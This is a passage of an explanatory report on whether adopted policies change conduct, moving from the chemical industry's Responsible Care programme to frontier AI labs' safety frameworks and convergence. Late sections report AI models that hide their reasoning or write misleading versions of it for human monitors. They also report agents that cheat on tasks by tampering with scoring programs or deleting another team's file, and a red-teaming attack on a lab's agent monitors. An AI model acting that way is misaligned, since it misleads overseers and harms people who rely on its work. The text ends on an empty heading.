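7. Accept more than one answer where the evidence supports it. A few banks may have created the seat to control losses, a regulator may then have required it of the largest, and the rest may have followed because analysts had begun to ask about it. If two explanations predict the same banks in the same order, the case should stay unclassified until someone finds evidence on which they disagree.

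## Checking whether adopted policies change conduct

A bank can give its head of risk a seat on the executive committee and go on lending exactly as before. Researchers use the term "decoupling" for adopting a policy on paper without changing practice. Where decoupling is common, firms with the same policies can behave quite differently, so counting how many have adopted a policy reveals little about what they do.

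### Why organisations separate policy from practice

The idea comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many offices, programmes and procedures to gain legitimacy, which brings them money and support and makes them more likely to survive.

General rules often fit particular work badly. A government-required curriculum, for example, may not suit the children in a given classroom. A school would teach worse if it enforced the curriculum strictly and lose support if it openly rejected it. Decoupling lets the school avoid both problems. Its managers adopt the curriculum but leave the teaching to teachers' judgement, keep the goals vague and collect little data on results. Meyer and Rowan also give the example of hospitals, which they say aim to treat patients rather than cure them and try to ignore information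 on cure rates.

An organisation can keep its formal policies separate from its daily work only as long as everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Inspection threatens that assumption, so Meyer and Rowan expect such organisations to keep it to a minimum. They also expect accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments to accept this, because taking credentials at face value is more comfortable than checking them.

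### Text, powers and results

To detect decoupling, a researcher must compare the text a firm adopted, the resources and powers it assigned, and the outcome. Suppose two mining companies adopt the same rule that a safety officer may stop any dangerous work. Meanwhile, injuries at similar companies without the rule fall from 40 to 36 per 1,000 workers.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Officer may stop dangerous work | The same |
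| Resources and powers | 12 inspectors, reports to the board | No staff, reports to the head of production |
| Times the officer stopped work | 9 | 0 |
| Injuries per 1,000 workers | 40 before, 25 after | 40 before, 36 after |

Both companies can truthfully say that injuries fell after they adopted the rule, but B's fall of 4 is no larger than the fall at companies without the rule, while A's is larger by 11. If injuries at A had also fallen by only 4, despite the inspectors and the nine stoppages, A would have carried out a policy that didn't work. That failure differs from decoupling, and stricter enforcement wouldn't fix it.

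### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known case in which researchers could check outcomes. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and people who lived far from any plant didn't distinguish between companies. The industry's main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of it.

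*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that members signed up to ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a firm could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

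Isomorphism theory gives some reason to think this could work anyway, because firms could embarrass laggards at meetings, absorb new professional values and copy each other's methods. Many economists instead expected poor performers to join to deflect criticism and then do little.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the reports on toxic releases that US plants above a certain size have had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. They took 246 chemicals and weighted each by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each sector and year, they then predicted a plant's emissions from its number of employees:

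predicted emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus this prediction, in standardised units. A firm's score is the average for its plants, weighted by number of employees. If a firm has 300 employees at a plant that scores +1 and 100 at a plant that scores −1, its score is (300 − 100) ÷ 400 = 0.5, which means it is dirtier than its sector.

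The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more for their size and sector. The table shows how much faster or slower members reduced their relative emissions each year after the programme began.

| Comparison | Members minus non-members | Standard error |
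|---|---|---|
| Between firms | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Within each firm over time | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Between plants | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Within each plant over time | −0.009 | 0.021 |

All four estimates are negative, so members improved more slowly, but only the two comparisons between members and non-members are statistically significant. The other two rely on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore claim with more confidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

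King and Lenox also looked at total emissions. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by 10.8 percentage points among non-members but by only 10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7 points among members. They conclude that members were improving no faster than before. For individual plants, the same calculation gives a larger rise for members, 13.1 − 7.4 = 5.7 points, but this is still less than the 13.1 points for non-members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member, like company B in the example, could report large reductions that the programme did not cause.

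Comparing members with non-members could miss some of the programme's benefit. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the firms outside it, which then cleaned up under pressure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also point to self-selection: firms may have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, in which case they would have lagged anyway. The researchers therefore used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, local pressure in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They still found no average reduction in pollution, and some signs of an increase.

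### Accidents and outside certification

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66. The first estimate implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year without membership, so the second would be a reduction of about 15 percent.

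The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also estimate that accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, a larger drop than they estimate for all accidents. But even a 15 percent reduction would mean Responsible Care wasn't purely ceremonial. Members may have taken the safety codes more seriously than the pollution code because an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

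The programme also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed the programme. Meyer and Rowan would expect a visible policy to bring this kind of legitimacy, but the smaller harm could also mean that outsiders had correctly noticed members becoming safer.

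In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years, according to the draft paper *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

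The published version of the paper (2019), which followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions, even though certification had seemed to supply what the original programme lacked. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

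The most likely reason is that the auditors certified that a firm had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard set no level of emissions. A firm could pass honestly and pollute as much as before. Certification of this kind ensures that a firm assigns the resources its written policy calls for, but leaves open whether the policy or the resources affect the outcome.

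### Pay plans and buybacks that stayed on paper

The research on Responsible Care doesn't show who inside a firm decided how seriously to take the codes. The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac came closer to showing this by studying policies that chief executives had personal reasons to avoid.

In the 1980s, investors pressed large US companies to link executives' pay to performance. Many adopted long-term incentive plans, which award shares or cash only if the firm meets targets over three to six years. Westphal and Zajac (1998) note in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* that many of these firms then made trivially small awards or none. Their earlier paper, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), found that this was especially common where the chief executive was powerful and where the firm had been performing poorly. Early adopters were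 more likely to use their plans than later ones, which were more likely to have adopted them for legitimacy. Tolbert and Zucker found a similar change in why American cities adopted civil service reform.

The 1998 study of more than 400 corporations over ten years suggests that share prices rose when firms announced plans, whether or not the firms went on to use them. Adopting a plan without using it also made other reforms less likely, including ones that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. An unused policy can therefore be worse than having no policy, because it reduces the pressure to adopt one that would change conduct.

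*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined share buybacks over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A buyback plan returns cash to shareholders, which leaves executives less to spend on expansion. The plan states how many shares the firm may buy but not when, so a firm can announce one and buy few shares or none. Firms were less likely to follow through if top executives had power over the board, or if their leaders had learnt, from experience or from contacts at other firms, that a firm could adopt a policy without carrying it out. Firms can evidently copy this decoupling as well as the policies themselves.

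In *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), the finance professor David Ikenberry says that companies do sometimes announce buybacks they never mean to carry out, but that this is rare. Both findings could be right, since Westphal and Zajac measured how much of their plans firms carried out, and a firm may abandon a sincere plan because it needs the cash.

These studies show how the two theories can explain different stages of one policy. Suppose investors demand incentive plans and all ten firms in a field adopt one. At five firms with independent boards, awards under the plan make up 40 percent of the chief executive's pay. At the other five, where the chief executive dominates the board, they make up 2 percent. Because every firm adopted a plan, a researcher who looked only at adoption would credit isomorphism and miss that the chief executive's power accounts for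 all the variation in awards.

Still, this is better evidence that leaders' power matters than that their beliefs do. Most chief executives prefer secure pay, so those who are free to ignore an incentive plan will usually do so, whatever their values. Upper echelons theory also requires that leaders with equal power implement the same policy differently because they believe different things. That is easier to imagine for a safety policy, which some leaders privately want and others consider a nuisance.

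### How policies adopted for show can come to bind

Meyer and Rowan argued that people who publicly express confidence in a policy also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, so they didn't regard ceremonial adoption as fraud. Suppose a company appoints an environmental manager only to please its critics. She has a professional reputation to protect, she keeps records that a court might later ask for, and she hires people who care about the job. After five years, all this may make it awkward for the company to ignore her.

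The evidence on whether adopted policies change conduct is mixed. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, cite a 1992 study in which Edelman found that US equal-employment laws led organisations to change their formal structure and, later, their practice, although the organisations had a large say in what counted as compliance. But Westphal and Zajac cite another study by Edelman and colleagues, of a small liberal arts college where an affirmative action officer issued policy statements that satisfied the law while preserving discretion over whom the college hired and promoted. What such staff achieve probably depends on whom they answer to and whether they can overrule anyone.

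Outsiders can also press a firm or an industry to keep its promises. Responsible Care had publicly promised lower pollution, and King and Lenox used the government's emissions data to check. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's head said it was taking the research seriously, and pointed to a new management system and outside verification of security. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. The later studies of certification suggest that this is too generous. Outsiders seem to have changed the programme's rules and checks without measurably changing emissions.

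Self-regulation had more effect in the nuclear industry than in the chemical industry because it could lead to penalties. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox infer that self-regulation may need sanctions from informed outsiders, though they note that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition.

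Finally, a voluntary practice can become law. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. By then, a firm that had signed the codes for show would have been legally required to do much of what they contained. The figures don't establish whether the programme encouraged these laws or merely preceded them.

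### Signs of a working policy

| What to look at | Working policy | Ceremonial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Sets a limit or result that the firm could fail to meet | Lists aims and activities without amounts or dates |
| People in charge | Have a budget, access to data and the power to stop others | Have a title and report to the people they should restrain |
| Checks | Outsiders measure results and publish them | The firm assesses itself, or auditors confirm that procedures exist |
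| Breaches | Have cost someone money, a job or membership | Have had no consequences |
| Decisions | Have gone against the firm's immediate interest | Are the ones the firm would have made anyway |
| Results | Improve more than at similar firms without the policy | Improve no more than elsewhere |

The last row is the most informative, but it requires outcome data from both adopters and non-adopters. King and Lenox doubt that anyone could have repeated their study in most other industries. Without such data, the best substitutes are the powers of the people in charge and the record of decisions that required a sacrifice.

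If a policy has never stopped a firm from doing anything, the firm may be ignoring it or may not yet have faced a case that called for it. These explanations are especially hard to tell apart for AI labs' frameworks for rare and extreme dangers. It helps to find the case that came closest to triggering the policy and ask who raised the concern, who had the authority to decide and what the firm would have lost by stopping. Westphal and Zajac's results suggest looking most closely at firms that adopted the policy late, were doing badly at the time or have a chief executive whom the board can't control.

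## Testing frontier AI labs for convergence

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. No company had published one before September 2023, and twelve had by March 2025. These labs have very different leaders, and the publication dates are public, so the frameworks are a good case for testing which pressures make labs alike.

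Most frameworks use thresholds. OpenAI's has a "High" threshold for a model that could help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, meaning it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

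### Who published a framework, and when

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first to put it into practice. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised governments to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The table sets each company's first version, including drafts, beside the main pledges and laws.

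| Date | New frameworks on METR's list | Pledges and laws |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | None |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | UK AI Safety Summit, the month before |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Seoul commitments, a few days later |
| Summer 2024 | Naver, Magic | EU AI Act becomes law |
| September 2024 | None | California's governor vetoes a strict bill, S.B. 1047 |
| February to March 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, G42, Cohere, NVIDIA | Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul |
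| July 2025 | None | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | None | California's SB 53 signed |
| December 2025 | None | New York's RAISE Act signed |

All twelve frameworks came before the EU code and the two American laws, so none of these rules directly caused a company to publish its first framework. Companies may have acted in anticipation, either to be ready for a law or to persuade legislators that a law was unnecessary. The AI Act and S.B. 1047 gave them reason to do so in 2024, but only two companies published frameworks that summer, and none did the following autumn.

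The first three dates look like copying. OpenAI followed Anthropic after three months, and Google DeepMind followed OpenAI after five. Google DeepMind's date is ambiguous, though, because Google signed the Seoul commitments days later and presumably knew what they would contain.

The deadline explains the later dates better than copying does. Five companies published frameworks in the 17 months from September 2023 to January 2025. Seven did in the next two months, about twelve times the earlier monthly rate. Imitation usually speeds up gradually as examples accumulate, and no new example appeared that winter to explain such a jump.

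The jump also occurred among companies that had accepted a demand to write a framework, as we would expect if the demand caused it. All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek, which had not signed, is not on it. This evidence is weaker than it would be if governments had chosen the signatories, because companies that already meant to write a framework had more reason to sign.

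The pressure was only weakly coercive, because the commitments carried no penalty. Ten months after the deadline, METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Governments also asked for something that leading labs had already begun to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that the commitments reflect negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The deadline therefore better explains when most companies published their frameworks than why the frameworks took the form they did.

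### Laws that followed the labs

AI firms' safety practices came before the rules, whereas coercive pressure normally starts with a rule. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Four duties recur throughout: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. Leading labs had accepted versions of all four before any of the bills became law.

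CSIS found that the strictest American proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later bills revived that idea. Legislators removed a duty to use outside evaluators from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California legislators added the same duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. The new laws are therefore poor evidence that states made the labs alike, because the labs' existing practices and lobbying influenced what the states were willing to require.

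The laws may still keep the labs alike from now on. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so a future chief executive who doesn't want one can't simply withdraw it. The EU code has less influence on companies that reject it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, although both already had frameworks.

S.B. 315, a law Illinois recently approved, allows a cleaner test of coercion because it requires outside evaluation. If labs that had avoided such evaluations begin them around the time the requirement takes effect, and labs not covered by the law don't, the law will be the most likely cause.

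Governments can also put pressure on labs without passing a law. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered requiring government review before release, but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. Around the same time, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal testing centre evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, so five rivals now have the same arrangement with the government. The three labs joined while officials were discussing something stricter, which fits coercive pressure better than the first frameworks did.

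### How alike the frameworks are

METR's 2025 comparison checks each framework for nine elements. The table counts them for each company.

| Company | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment, tests that draw out a model's full capabilities |
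| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development, full-capability tests, timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, full-capability tests |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, full-capability tests, timing of tests |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment or development, full-capability tests, timing of tests |

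Together the twelve frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement. METR compiled its list for the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) from what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared, so those three were bound to score well. The other nine companies' frameworks contain 62 of 81 elements, or 77 percent.

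The twelve companies agree most on the promises that restrict them least. All of them commit to safeguards on the models they release, some form of accountability, and updating their policies. Only eight set out conditions for halting development, and only seven promise tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. A promise to revise a policy from time to time is easy to keep, but stopping training might lose a company a year's lead.

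Two of the outliers have different businesses from the other labs: NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Cohere sells models to companies for office work. Cohere's framework concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, which a business customer is more likely to encounter than a biological weapon. xAI's framework relies more than most on benchmark scores, which is harder to explain by its business because its models compete directly with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

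Frameworks with the same elements can cover different dangers. Of the twelve companies, eleven address chemical or biological weapons and eleven address cyberattacks or malicious software. Only six address AI that automates AI research, which many researchers fear could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Meta's framework has all nine elements but covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

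The companies also specify the same element differently. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five of the longest-standing frameworks and found a similar high-level structure but different terms and procedures. Anthropic gives responsibility to one Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI to an advisory group and Microsoft to executive officers. Some companies promise to consult outside experts, while others promise third-party tests, which can reveal much more. Counting only whether frameworks include "accountability" would miss these differences.

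On biological weapons, by contrast, the labs' policies are similar in substance as well as in their headings. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds separate a model that helps people with basic technical training from one that substantially helps expert teams, for instance by designing new weapons. OpenAI separates novices who make known threats from experts who make new ones. Microsoft's "High" level combines much the same two cases and, like Anthropic, gives a science education as its example of moderate skill. The Seoul commitments didn't prescribe these categories. Such similar wording suggests copying or common advisers, though the labs may have reached the categories independently, since it is obvious to think about weapons in terms of who can build what.

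### Shared advisers, associations and staff

METR, one such adviser, offers sample frameworks in *Published company policies* and invites labs that are considering one to get in touch. It has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for these models. The same specialists can therefore influence what labs write and what regulators later expect of them. This is the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell attributed to professions, although the profession here is very small, with only a handful of evaluators.

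The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, allows a rough test. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. If the association spreads a standard, its members' frameworks should resemble each other more than they resemble those of other companies.

| Companies | Elements present | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Six members | 53 of 54 | 98% |
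| Members other than the three whose policies METR began with | 26 of 27 | 96% |
| Six non-members | 36 of 54 | 67% |

The gap is large, and removing the three original policies barely changes it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon wrote much fuller frameworks than Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, which published in the same weeks under the same deadline, so the deadline can't explain the difference. Shared advice could. So could size, since the members are mostly very large companies with staff to spare, or selection, since the forum admits only companies that already show a commitment to safety. G42 of Abu Dhabi is the exception among non-members, with nine elements. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in it the year before, so G42 may have been responding to an investor's expectations.

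Staff also carry ideas between the labs. For example, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. If people in these jobs form a profession with its own standards, employees of rival labs should worry about the same things regardless of who runs each lab.

For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Mills reports that many employees of both companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. The sources describe models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors.

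This is suggestive evidence of normative pressure, but two dozen people willing to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of either workforce. The two companies' employees may also agree simply because they have seen similar models misbehave in similar ways. Even if employees share a standard, they may lack the power to make their company follow it. Some told Mills that executives are out of touch with the risks and might put profits first.

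### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

Competition pushes labs in a different direction than professional opinion does. If customers and investors reward the strongest model, a lab that pauses to improve its safeguards may lose them to a lab that doesn't. The labs' safety frameworks increasingly allow for this possibility.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting those recommendations on its own.

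The remaining commitments depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
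| All rivals with such models, or close to them, have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A rival is close and lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would strongly consider a pause |

Another clause commits Anthropic to making a serious effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but does not necessarily commit it to delay.

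One rival without strong safeguards is enough to rule out the second situation. Suppose five rivals are close, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival's safeguards, and labs keep much of that information secret. As more labs reach the frontier, the clause becomes less likely to require anyone to wait.

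Anthropic says it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed weak regulation.

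These statements are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe they face competitive pressure, or want others to think so, but weaker evidence that competition left the company no choice. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before a reckless rival had forced it to choose.

Other labs had written similar exceptions earlier. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the adjustment and remained more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them. A footnote in Anthropic's own version 2.2 already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The 2026 rewrite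 therefore moved Anthropic closer to a position that its main competitors already held, which is convergence towards weaker commitments.

Williams and Freund worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that others will use the change to justify weakening their own policies. Anthropic was the first lab to publish such a policy, so firms that treat it as a model may also copy its retreat. Researchers could check this by recording which labs loosen their frameworks after February 2026 and whether they cite Anthropic or a change in their own circumstances.

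### Negotiating a common limit

Labs could get around the problem by all accepting the same limit at once. By September 2026, Amodei had published an essay about pacing the frontier. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist cited it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which suggested that labs compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in six has a perplexity of 6. Pretraining loss, which researchers usually plot, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so it would fall from 2.08 to 1.79. Labs could agree, for example, that none of them will go below a perplexity of 6 until that lab can understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own record, even though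 doing so would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same.

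Anthropic replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. He added that labs could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

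Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Among models with the same perplexity whose weights anyone can download, scores on a general index of capability rose about 52 percent as fast as scores at the frontier of such models. If the frontier gained 10 points a year, models held at one perplexity would gain about 5, with a margin of error from 3.5 to 7.5. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading labs, which would have more reason to improve the rest of their training if perplexity were capped.

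The scientific disagreement may also have a commercial side. A perplexity limit would hurt the lab that leads in pretraining the most and a lab whose strength is reinforcement learning the least. Each company could find the arguments that suit it more persuasive even if Pachocki and Kaplan are both sincere.

The education technologist Stephen Downes was harsher, calling OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). He has a point, because a limit that can move restrains a lab only if someone else decides when it moves. OpenAI also hasn't settled what a lab must do to pass the first check, which it wants to focus on how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

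The labs have not yet adopted a common standard, but two direct rivals have accepted that they need one and have begun to publish comparable data. The exchange fits normative pressure, since senior scientists at both companies are arguing over a measure that their field uses. It also shows competition, because each company wants assurance that the other would slow down too. An agreement could make Anthropic's clause more demanding. If every close rival had shown that its safeguards met a shared standard, Anthropic would have to match them or wait.

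### Whether labs keep to their frameworks

Researchers can't yet compare catastrophes at labs with and without frameworks, the way King and Lenox compared emissions, so they have to check whether labs kept individual commitments. Some labs missed the first commitment, which was to publish a framework. METR counted no framework from eight signatories. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

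Anthropic has kept some of its promises. It committed to outside review of its risk reports, and METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. METR also reviewed a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A company with a purely ceremonial policy would be unlikely to invite scrutiny that could embarrass it.

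Anthropic's policy also provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, but that review will not judge the results. The audits of Responsible Care had the same weakness. The reviews of risk reports go further because reviewers can dispute Anthropic's conclusions in public, but they can't stop a release.

The pause commitment shows a different way for policy and practice to diverge. Anthropic changed the text before the commitment became burdensome, rather than being caught training a model in breach of it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding the company to a mast. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment. Anthropic had always reserved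 the right to revise the policy, but rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can revise when it becomes inconvenient.

Both leading labs also report slowing down. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI has described a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models that weakened its competitive position. If these accounts are accurate, both labs slowed down for safety when no law required it. But the accounts come from the companies themselves, and to assess them, outsiders would need to know how long each delay lasted and what the lab would have done without it.

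### Which pressures fit the evidence

The labs have converged most clearly on publishing a safety framework. Imitation may explain the first few frameworks, but the deadline companies accepted in Seoul best explains the many that followed in early 2025. The laws came too late to cause this convergence, though they now make it harder to reverse.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum wrote documents with similar contents, while other companies' documents are much less alike. Because companies facing the same deadline wrote such different documents, shared advisers and professional contacts are a more likely reason for the similarity than the deadline. Company size is the main alternative explanation.

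Commitments to stop have also become more alike, as Anthropic joined its rivals in making the strictest measures depend on what others do. The companies explain these conditions by pointing to competition, but no lab has yet faced the situation the clauses describe. It is much less certain whether the safeguards themselves have converged, because outsiders can compare the documents far more easily than what happens inside the labs.

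## Testing frontier AI labs for the mark of their leaders

AI labs with similar safety frameworks build models that behave very differently. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent might, for example, tamper with the program that scores its work, or free up disk space by deleting a file that another team is using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs (Gray Swan, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*), while Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, cheated in 50.9 percent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The usual statistical method can't test whether this gap exists because Sam Altman cares more about honest models than Musk does.

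### Why variance decomposition fails for AI labs

Variance decomposition separates a leader's effect from the firm's by comparing the same firm under different leaders. Demis Hassabis has run DeepMind since 2010, Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since 2021, and Musk has run xAI and its successor since 2023. Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, before the company sold any products, and the two people who replaced him in 2023 each held the job for a few days.

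In any recent data, each of these four labs has one leader, so adding leaders to a statistical model that already includes the labs adds no parameters. The analysis will attribute every difference between the labs to whichever the researcher enters first, lab or leader. Testing more AI models wouldn't help, because they would come from the same four labs under the same four people.

A researcher can still test whether it matters which lab built a model, but only with several models from each lab. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists average safety scores for one model from each of six labs, ranging from 0.84 for xAI to 0.98 for OpenAI. Because each lab has only one score, lab identity would explain 100 percent of the variance even if someone shuffled the scores among the labs.

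### A worked example with cheating rates

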